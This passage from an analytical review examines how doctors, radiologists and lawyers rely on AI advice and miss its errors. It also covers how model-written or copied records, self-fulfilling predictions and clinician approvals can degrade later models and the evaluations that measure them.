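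Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish trust, which is a state of mind, from reliance, which is what a person does. A doctor who doubts a model may still accept its draft because patients are waiting, so asking how much she trusts it will not show how often she approves drafts that contain mistakes.

How often a doctor accepts a model's drafts is not enough to show whether she can tell when the model is wrong. Suppose a model drafts 100 diagnoses, 80 of them correct. One doctor accepts the 80 correct drafts and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 60 of the correct drafts and all 20 wrong ones. Both accept 80 drafts, even though the second doctor misjudges 40 of the 100 cases.

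To tell these doctors apart, a hospital needs to know how often each accepts correct drafts and how often each accepts wrong ones, which it can't calculate without independent labels. Similarly, Sánchez points out that clinicians who almost never override a system may be accepting its advice uncritically, but the system may also be accurate, the cases easy, or the workflow too rigid to let them disagree.

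### What a check costs

Checking a diagnosis takes more work than inspecting a spot that CADe has marked. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (Barish, Auerbach and Ranji, 2026) gives an illustrative case. A woman with stomach cancer is in hospital with what looks like pneumonia and heart failure, and her breathing gets worse despite treatment. A language model suggests lung damage from her chemotherapy drug, which her doctor had not considered. The doctor has to select and summarise the important findings to get that suggestion, and consults lung specialists to act on it. Barish and colleagues say that using a language model shifts the cognitive work rather than removing it.

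A model's list of alternative diagnoses may be less reliable than its final diagnosis, which would make the list a risky shortcut for a doctor. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider.

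People also weigh the effort of a check against what they expect to gain from it, according to research cited in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026). Better models make checking harder to justify. Suppose a doctor's check takes five minutes and catches half of a model's errors. If the model is wrong in 20% of cases, she catches one error per ten checks, or 50 minutes of work. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, catching one error takes 100 checks, or more than eight hours. A busy doctor could reasonably stop checking the better model, although the errors that remain may be just as dangerous.

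A professional who could recognise doubtful answers could save time by checking only those. But fluent writing can make a wrong answer look credible, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models often state invented facts in the same confident tone as real ones.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, asked students and staff at a German institute to solve mathematical problems and let them use ChatGPT. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were correct. Participants' belief that their answers were correct exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. Their confidence that they could prove their answers correct was 13.8 points lower than that belief. They seem to have realised that they could not fully check the answers, but still overestimated how often they were right. This is weak evidence about professionals, because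 only 21 to 36 people took part in each round and there was no comparison group.

### When doctors have good advice

Doctors can gain little from consulting a model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and the adjusted difference of two points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

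Physicians would have scored far higher if they had copied the model's answers. Goh and colleagues suggested that some may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but did not test these explanations. Only the last two are under-reliance, since a doctor who prompts the model badly may never see its best answer.

Later trials have found larger gains. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan in which all participants had been trained to use language models. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the cases and scoring method from Goh's trial but gave 70 US clinicians a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The model analysed each case independently, then listed where it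 and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each diagnosis. Some clinicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

| Trial | Usual resources only | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
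| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% |

In Goh's trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, and physicians who used the model gained about an eighth of that difference. In the later trials, they gained more than half of the difference. This comparison is rough because the figures for Goh's trial are medians and the others are averages. The trained physicians in Pakistan scored significantly lower than the model alone, but the clinicians in Everett's trial did not.

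Everett and colleagues credit the structured workflow, because the underlying model performed about as well as it had in Goh's trial. This is plausible, but their 75% baseline came from the first answers of clinicians who then saw the model's analysis, and people might improve an answer just by returning to the case. The result for clinicians who saw the model's analysis first avoids this problem because it compares different people. In the Pakistan trial, physicians without the model scored only 42.6%, so the model had much more room to help. That trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training contributed.

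Doctors can also gain from a model when choosing tests and treatments. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a randomised trial in which 92 practising physicians made these choices in five cases. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) report in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* that the trial found a modest improvement.

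Consulting a model can make some answers worse even when it improves scores on average. Among the clinicians in Everett's trial who answered before consulting the model, doing so raised their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and lowered them in 12.

Everett and colleagues also measured how closely the model's diagnoses followed the clinician's, which is the problem with second opinions described earlier. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% when the model had. Yet at least 96% of participants said seeing the model's recommendations increased their confidence in their own list.

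Physicians with a model spent slightly less time on each case, on average, than those without one, though the differences could be chance. In Goh's trial, they averaged 519 seconds, compared with 565 for the others, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In Pakistan, the averages were 604 and 635 seconds. Physicians would probably have needed more time with a model if they had worked out each case as usual and then checked the model's answer. But the model may have saved them time on writing or searching, so these figures do not show how much checking they did.

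### When the advice is wrong

Those trials tested the advice as the model gave it. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) added errors on purpose. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, who had completed 20 hours of training in AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases.

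In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

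These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap in reasoning scores on the other three would be about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some physicians never saw the planted errors. The effect on those who did was probably larger.

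The trial shows that these physicians could still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. There was also no group working without a model, so the trial can't separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of missing good advice. A physician who spotted every planted error would have lacked the correct advice that the other group got on those cases. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect this missing help, with the rest due to being misled.

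Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own. In the Polish-language consultations described earlier, the physicians were wrong in nearly all the cases that all five systems got wrong. If models and doctors often get the same cases wrong, a doctor will find a model's natural errors harder to notice than errors planted in cases she could solve. The natural errors may also add less harm, because she would have made many of the same mistakes without the model.

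Cusacovich and colleagues measured this overlap. In their simulation, 13 Spanish family doctors questioned virtual patients in 260 voice consultations. A GPT-4o-based assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations when they could see it, compared with 38.8% when they could not.

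Given the results with hidden suggestions, only 17 points of the 55.8% could be attributed to automation bias, and even that difference might be chance (p = 0.09). The assistant also helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three choices in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. That comparison favours the assistant, since the doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

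Even if newer models make fewer errors, doctors may not notice the ones that remain. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) again planted errors in three of six cases, this time in advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and found that warning cues raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points. The trial had no group that received only correct advice, so it does not show how much the errors lowered scores.

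*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial with real patients. It compared notes by physicians whose patients had used a chatbot called PreA with notes by physicians whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They conclude that physicians were not adopting the chatbot's text directly. But physicians who ignored the chatbot, even when it was right, would also have produced similar notes, so the comparison is evidence against wholesale copying but provides little evidence about whether physicians caught the chatbot's errors.

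### Radiologists and image software

Experiments with radiologists offer a better test of whether expertise protects people from wrong advice. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The researchers showed them simulated AI ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

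| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestions were correct, experience made almost no difference to how often radiologists gave the right rating. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced to give the right rating, although they still got more than half wrong. A test that used only correct suggestions would therefore have missed the benefit of experience. The result supports the idea that losing skill would leave people less able to catch errors, but the study compared radiologists with different levels of experience and did not follow anyone whose skill declined.

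It also complicates the contrast between images and text. A suggested rating is a conclusion about the whole image, much like a diagnosis from a language model, so a radiologist cannot check it by looking at one marked spot. How easily a professional can spot an error may depend more on the form of the output than on whether the system works with pictures or words.

Even software that marks suspicious spots on a scan is hard to check when it marks nothing. To confirm that an unmarked mammogram is clear, a radiologist has to search the whole image, just as they would without the software. In an eye-tracking study covered by Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI.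 Their eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong.

Both experiments contained far more errors than a clinic would normally see. Nearly a third of Dratsch's test suggestions were wrong, and the eye-tracking study used examinations deliberately selected to include many errors. Sánchez therefore treats the results as evidence that radiologists can be misled, but does not use them to estimate how often this happens in practice.

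The effect in practice could be smaller, because radiologists may take more care when a patient's health is at stake. It could also be larger, because frequent errors give people reason to be suspicious, and a radiologist whose software has been right for months has less reason to doubt it.

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, which used working software and real patients, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. If the readers did overlook cancers that the AI had missed, they found more than enough others to make up for it. A system's errors can mislead people, but the system can still improve their work overall if those errors are rare enough.

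Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. The problem seems to be how people take advice when they are uncertain, so telling doctors that a machine wrote something may not make them more careful. But a widely used model can repeat the same error in many hospitals, whereas one colleague's mistaken belief affects the cases she is asked about.

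### Invented citations in court

Professionals sometimes miss errors that are easy to check. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had invented. They filed it in *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a federal court in New York. In 2023, Judge Kevin Castel penalised the lawyers, who had continued to stand by the invented cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

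A lawyer can check whether a case exists by searching a legal database. That takes far less effort than repeating a diagnosis, so the effort of checking can't fully explain how invented citations ended up in the brief. Someone who doesn't suspect that a citation could be invented won't make even a quick check. One brief doesn't show how often lawyers make this mistake, but it does show that they can miss errors that are easy to check.

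Invented cases are the errors a court is most likely to discover, because opposing lawyers and the judge can look them up. A real case that does not support the lawyer's argument is harder to catch, since someone has to read and understand it. Counts of invented citations would therefore miss many of the errors that take legal skill to detect.

Counts of reported incidents are similarly limited because they include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so they cannot show what proportion of errors professionals catch. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI of all kinds, for cases in which people had relied on a system without adequate checking. The number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI use spread, and they remained a sustained share of all reports. The researchers used three language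 models to classify the entries, and one researcher then validated the results.

### Whether confidence follows accuracy

Professionals do not need to catch every error if they can tell when they are unsure and ask for help. But AI advice can raise people's confidence without making that confidence more accurate. De Jong cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people performed better with a language model but overestimated how well they had done. Most sent the model only one prompt.

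*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a similar problem with a specialised system that helps clinicians diagnose autism in children. Clinicians were correct in 62.5% of cases when the system's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to be more confident when the system was on, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Their confidence did not reflect whether the system's suggestions were right. A clinician who feels equally sure either way will not know which cases to take to a colleague.

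Experience with a system's mistakes might correct misplaced trust over time. De Jong describes experiments by Kahr and colleagues in which people made a series of legal decisions with AI advice. Participants' trust changed with the system's accuracy, the kind of explanation it gave and when errors occurred. This is some evidence that people adjust their trust in a way that could slow a decline in both skill and accuracy, but they can do so only after errors they recognise.

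In a field study, also by Kahr and colleagues, logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust could have been calibrated, if they had learned where the system failed and checked its plans there, or it could have been habit. De Jong points out that studies of this kind track whether people rely on a system appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it.

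## Whether models learn from their own influence

When a doctor misses an error in a model's draft, the error enters the patient's record, and developers may later train or test models on that record. A model's influence can return to it by four routes, and the evidence for them differs in kind:

| Route | Example | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written text becomes training text | A vendor trains on discharge letters that an earlier model drafted | Shown in laboratory experiments |
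| Model output becomes the recorded answer | A radiologist adopts the software's reading, which then counts as the diagnosis | Calculated from assumed rates of copying |
| A prediction changes the outcome | A warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event | Proved for simple cases and simulated with hospital data |
| Approvals and edits become training signals | A doctor's signature counts as a good mark for the draft | Conjectured |

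The first and last routes cause harm only if someone trains a model on the results. The other two can also mislead a hospital testing a model it never updates.

### Training on model-written text

Model collapse begins with the loss of rare cases. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a later stage in which a model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

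The main cause is that a finite sample can miss rare things. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 patient records. There is a 37% chance that none of those records mentions the disease. If none does, and the model then writes the 1,000 records used to train its successor, those records cannot include the disease either. Common diseases still appear, so the output looks normal.

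The loss of variety can be calculated for a simple case in which a developer fits a normal distribution (bell curve) to a laboratory value, draws 100 values from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. The usual maximum-likelihood formula underestimates variance because it measures spread around the sample's own average, which lies slightly closer to the sampled values than the true average does. Each new fit therefore has, on average, 99% of the previous variance. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original. With that variance, the share of readings more than two original standard deviations from the average would fall from 4.6% to about 0.1%.

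Now suppose 10 of the 100 values in each round are fresh measurements from real patients. If *v* is the variance as a share of the original, the next round's expected variance is 0.99 × (0.9*v* + 0.1). The variance settles at about 91% of the original, and the extreme readings still make up about 3.6% of values.

Neither calculation includes drift in the average. Without fresh data, the average would typically move by about 0.8 of an original standard deviation over 100 rounds. In a theorem by Shumailov and colleagues, the fitted curve moves ever further from the truth while its variance shrinks to zero. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that drift in the average causes this growing distance.

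The expected variance also overstates how much variance a typical chain of models keeps. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that developers care about the one chain they train, since nobody can afford to train many chains and average them. In this example, a typical chain keeps only about 13% of its variance. The average is higher because a few chains stay wide.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a synthetic version of the same size, trained the next model on that version, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well and sometimes wrote passages that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models lost only a little performance.

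Even without original data, the models' decline was real but stopped short of gibberish. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier report of the experiment, the models' error rose, fell somewhat and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

### What keeping real data changes

The worst results come from throwing the original data away, which developers have little reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories. Error rose round after round when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to everything they already had. When they used an equally large training set made entirely of synthetic stories, performance still declined, though more slowly than with replacement, so the original stories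 mattered as well as the amount of text.

However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the first data helps, but not that human writing in particular does. The researchers also tested models that generate images of faces. Even when they kept the real photographs, error rose gradually, and the later images no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

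Some of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found eight definitions in 28 papers. One team may call any increase in error a collapse, while another reserves the word for error that grows without limit, so they can disagree about whether the same graph shows a collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, but they take seriously the loss of rare cases, which is the definition that matters most for medicine.

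Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, considered a developer who keeps all the data but cannot tell which of it is real. They proved that, for normal distributions, the estimates eventually converge to the true values if each new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small. But convergence can be slow when most of the data is synthetic. Their equations imply that halving the squared error in the estimated average takes about 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is synthetic, compared with about twice as much if most of the batch is real.

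By contrast, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two results rest on different assumptions about the synthetic data. Turgeman and Tirer refit the model that generates the data in every round, so its errors shrink as real data arrive. *Strong Model Collapse* considers synthetic data that differ from real data in some lasting way. A clinical model with a persistent blind spot would be closer to the second case.

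The type of synthetic text also matters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to three billion parameters, on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. Web pages that a model had rephrased did no harm. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from keywords or outlines were a poor substitute for web text, and some mixtures containing them showed the pattern that collapse theory predicts.

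Training on rephrased text may have done no harm because rephrasing preserves much of what a person originally wrote. But Kang and colleagues ran only one round of training on synthetic text, so they could not see whether errors build up over generations. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that formal analyses follow a single chain of models. Real training data mix the output of many models, and nobody knows whether that slows the loss of variety or spreads the same errors more widely.

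Small amounts of contamination may also be hard to detect from a model's performance. *SynthSentry* (Myakala and Namburi, 2026) presents a way to screen text for synthetic material before training. Myakala and Namburi found no loss of accuracy from contamination at the small scale they tested. Removing more text than was synthetic also carried a risk.

### Medical reports and X-rays

Medical data might be especially vulnerable because so much in medicine depends on unusual findings. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with clinical notes, radiology reports and chest X-rays. In the text experiments, they started each generation from the same general-purpose model and trained it only on reports the previous generation had written.

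Vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200 after four generations in a test with GPT-2, an old and small language model, and 216,307 radiology reports. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, failed on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients in a way that vocabulary size alone would have hidden. Its vocabulary more than tripled, but much of the growth came from irrelevant words, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common.

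The researchers also trained a system that writes reports from X-rays. They trained each generation on the same 9,781 real images, but with reports written by the previous generation. The share of reports with "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Using real images did not prevent this because the system was learning to match faulty descriptions of them.

Image generators lost variety too. After four generations, 70% of the patients in synthetic X-rays appeared to be male, up from 53% in the real ones, and their ages clustered around the middle of the range.

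Adding real reports helped, but how much depended on the measure. With no real data, GPT-2's perplexity on authentic reports, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, rose to 39 times its starting level, compared with about 1.5 times with 25% real data. But the 25% mixture left the model with a vocabulary of only 43 words, compared with 62 with no real data. He and colleagues conclude that half to three-quarters of the training data may need to be real. Training on more synthetic reports made perplexity worse.

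These experiments show that medical models can collapse in a closed loop, but they are a poor guide to how quickly this would happen in hospitals. He and colleagues acknowledge that they accelerated the process. They also state that the last generation reported a collapsed lung in 95% of images and called 95% of images normal, which is hard to reconcile. Their software may have counted phrases such as "no collapsed lung" as findings, but the detection rates for that condition need caution either way.

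The training loop also included no doctors. In a separate test, two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. The model trained on real summaries was already a poor starting point, and they changed 56.8% of its text. In the last two generations, they changed 87.6%. He and colleagues argue that casual reviewers would miss text that is fluent but unsafe. That may be true, but these physicians noticed the problems, and the test did not include physicians in a hurry.

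### AI-drafted notes in patients' records

Model-written text is reaching hospital records. He and colleagues cite figures showing that 31.5% of US hospitals had put generative AI into clinical use and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. Neither these figures nor the American Medical Association's survey of physicians measures how much of any record a model wrote, or how much doctors change before signing.

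There is less evidence that developers then train new models on those notes. He and colleagues cite other publications to say that this already happens, but their own experiments do not demonstrate it. Their main collection of radiology reports dates from 2011 to 2016, before hospitals had today's language models. The loop that Choudhury and Chaudhry warned of may already have begun, but none of the researchers discussed here has traced a fault in a working clinical model to notes that an earlier model wrote.

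Even if developers do use such notes, the effect should depend on where the content came from. When software drafts a note from a recorded conversation between doctor and patient, the facts come from outside the model, so the note is closer to the rephrased web pages that Kang and colleagues tested. A model that fills in a standard examination or a plausible plan adds its own content, as with the synthetic textbooks. The comparison is only suggestive, since a rephrased note can also leave out an important detail.

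Omissions may be the more serious problem. He and colleagues give the example of a patient with a slightly collapsed lung whose AI-assisted reports repeatedly read "no acute findings". Each report is fluent and would be correct for most patients. A developer who later trains a model on the file would be using an X-ray of a collapsed lung labeled as normal.

Hospitals normally keep old records, which resembles the safer policy of accumulating data. But medicine changes, so developers who want a model to reflect current drugs and guidelines have reason to favour recent notes. The more they favour recent notes, the closer they come to replacing the old data. Notes that humans wrote ten years ago also contain nothing about a disease that appeared last year.

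### Answers copied into the record

A label can be wrong even if a person typed every word of the note. Suppose that 100 patients have a disease. The model finds 80 of them, and clinicians working alone would find 70. Their errors are independent, so the clinicians would find 70% of the patients the model catches and 70% of those it misses. Clinicians copy the model's answer in 90% of cases and use their own judgment in the rest. This example leaves out false positives.

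The record contains 79 diagnoses, 72 from the copied cases (90% of 80) and 7 from the clinicians' own judgment (10% of 70). The model found all 72 of the copied diagnoses and 5.6 of the other 7, for a total of 77.6. Its sensitivity measured against the record is therefore 77.6/79, or about 98%, although its true sensitivity is still 80%.

| Share of cases copied | Sick patients diagnosed in the record | Of these, found by the model | Measured sensitivity |
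|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| 50% | 75 | 68 | 91% |
| 90% | 79 | 77.6 | 98% |
| All | 80 | 80 | 100% |

Raising the rate of copying from zero to 90% reduces the number of sick patients missing from the record from 30 to 21. But anyone using the record to test the model would now get the wrong answer instead of the right one, because nearly all the sick patients the model missed are recorded as healthy.

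The test also becomes poor at distinguishing between models. A model that finds only 60 of the 100 patients would score about 95% under the same conditions. A hospital comparing two vendors would see a three-point gap when the real gap is 20 points.

If a developer then trains a new model that reproduces the recorded labels exactly, that model will find 79 of the next 100 sick patients. Repeating the cycle gives 78.1, then 77.3, falling towards 70, the number the clinicians find alone. The model gradually loses its advantage over them, but its measured sensitivity never falls below 97%. This assumes that the clinicians' skill stays the same.

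This picture of training is also pessimistic, because a model can average out scattered mistakes in its labels and end up more accurate than they are. But that doesn't work for a mistake the labels repeat for every patient of a certain kind, such as those with a type of tumour that the first model always wrongly classifies as harmless.

If clinicians and the model tend to miss the same difficult cases, measuring the model against clinicians' records will overstate its sensitivity, even when the clinicians did not copy its output. Copying increases the overstatement.

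The 90% here is an assumption, since nobody has established how often clinicians copy an answer into the record. In the radiology experiments, people often followed wrong suggestions, but the experiments took place outside normal care and produced no patient records. Copied answers could also be hard to find afterwards. *MDEF-AI* describes a radiologist who looks less carefully at a scan because the software found nothing on it. If she misses a nodule, the file shows her oversight but not the software's part in it.

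Some systems could pass on such errors without anyone deciding to retrain them. Drabiak (2022), in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, distinguishes "locked" software, which changes only when its developer modifies it, from "adaptive" software, which updates itself from new data. She warns that if note-taking software enters a wrong word in a record connected to an adaptive system, the error could spread through the whole program. The risk is plausible, but her review gives no case of this happening.

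### Predictions that change the outcome

Researchers call a prediction "performative" when it changes the outcome it predicts. A medical prediction can be self-defeating, if a warning prompts treatment that prevents the predicted harm, or self-fulfilling, if doctors withhold treatment from a patient because a model predicts she will do badly.

Self-defeating predictions can make an accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of kidney failure. The model flags all of them, doctors treat them, and the treatment halves the risk. Only about 20 patients develop kidney failure, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk. If a developer retrains it without accounting for the treatment, it will estimate a 20% risk for similar patients. If doctors treat only patients with an estimated risk above 30%, they will leave the next 100 such patients untreated, and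 about 40 will develop kidney failure.

Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of problem using data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two US institutions. They examined what happens when developers retrain a model after use, create a new model after another has been in use, or run two models at once (OR Manager, *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*, 2023). The models, which predicted kidney injury and death, could impair both their own performance and that of other models (I.M. Matters, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). The records after deployment include patients who looked dangerously ill but recovered because someone acted on a warning, so models trained on those records learn to underestimate the danger of the same signs.

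The second and third scenarios mean that a hospital can damage a model without retraining it. A kidney model that prevents deaths also changes the data for a model that predicts death. Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. The study is a simulation. In a real hospital, the size of these effects would depend on how often clinicians act on warnings and how well the treatment works.

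A self-fulfilling prediction is more dangerous because the model can appear more accurate even as patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for advanced cancer. To avoid overtreatment, a hospital treats only the patients who a model predicts will live at least six months. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people who would have benefited most.

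In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When the hospital treats everyone, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for six months. After the hospital stops treating the second group, that group's survival falls to 20%, while the first group's stays at 60%. The model's AUC, the usual measure of how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A hospital that checked only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

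Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling in this way, even in a very simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that had previously treated everyone or no one. They then calculated results for a range of plausible treatment effects and found that this can happen without extreme values. In some cases, a harmful model's AUC rose by more than 0.1.

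A rising AUC can accompany either harm or benefit, depending on how doctors treated patients before they used the model. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, and the model led it to treat patients with a good outlook who benefited, the AUC would also rise.

Checking calibration, or whether predicted risks match what happens, would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But calibration would also worsen in the kidney example, where the model helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model that stays well calibrated after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes, so it was no use for deciding on treatment.

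Vaid's and van Amsterdam's teams studied models that predict a specific outcome, not language models. A language model might have a similar effect if it wrote in a note that a patient was unlikely to benefit from intensive care and doctors acted on it. This effect could be harder to trace, because the note would contain no numerical prediction to compare with the outcome.

Unlike a prediction, a diagnosis cannot make itself true, but it can keep anyone from discovering that it is wrong. If a doctor mistakes a heart attack for acid reflux and sends the patient home with reflux medication, the patient has no further heart tests, so his record may never contain the evidence against the diagnosis. A model can therefore influence its own labels even when the doctor who signs the note has not simply copied the model's answer.

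### Approvals and edits

Developers already train language models on people's judgments of model output, and hospital staff make such judgments all day. A developer could treat a doctor's signature on an unchanged model draft as approval and, when she rewrites a sentence, train the model to prefer her version.

Whether this helps depends on how carefully doctors read the drafts. If a model is right 80% of the time and doctors catch half its errors, as in the first example of a trust loop, 89% of the drafts they approve are correct. The approved drafts are then better training material than the full set. If doctors catch only one error in ten, the figure is 82%, and the approved drafts are only slightly better than the full set.

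Doctors are more likely to fix a draft that is obviously wrong than one that is wrong but reads well. Training on their approvals could therefore remove the errors that doctors notice and reward the ones they miss. A later model might make fewer mistakes overall, with a larger share of them hard to spot.

A doctor's edits are more informative than her signature because they show what she wanted instead. But she may edit a draft for tone or length and overlook the diagnosis, so the developer cannot assume that she checked the sentences she left unchanged. She may have left them because she agreed with them or because she was short of time.

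These are reasons to expect the effect, but none of the studies discussed here observed it, because none trained a model on clinicians' approvals or edits. He and colleagues came closest to having the training data, because their two physicians corrected 100 summaries. The researchers used the corrections to measure how bad the drafts were, not to train a model.

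## Whether skill loss and data loops reinforce each other

Skill loss and worsening data could each happen without the other, and they form a cycle only if each makes the other worse. Skill loss could harm the data because a less skilled doctor catches fewer errors, so more of them reach the records that developers use. It is less clear that bad data would cause more skill loss, because doctors who notice that a model is getting worse should do more of the work themselves and recover their skills.

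The cycle continues only if people keep relying on a model that is getting worse. They may do so because they have learned its mistakes, so its wrong answers look right to them, or because they have lost so much skill that even a worse model outperforms them. The records used to judge the model may also fail to show its decline, as in a trust loop.

### People who learn a model's mistakes

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment that came close to running the whole cycle in a laboratory. The researchers briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier (not a language model) on these answers, and it answered "more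 sad" 65% of the time. Another 50 people judged sets of faces and saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the classifier and 61% of the time by the last block of trials.

These figures count the answers people gave before seeing the classifier's answer to the same set, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

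The classifier exaggerated the original bias because its training answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3% bias added, its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because when the faces don't help predict the answer, the best guess is always the more common one.

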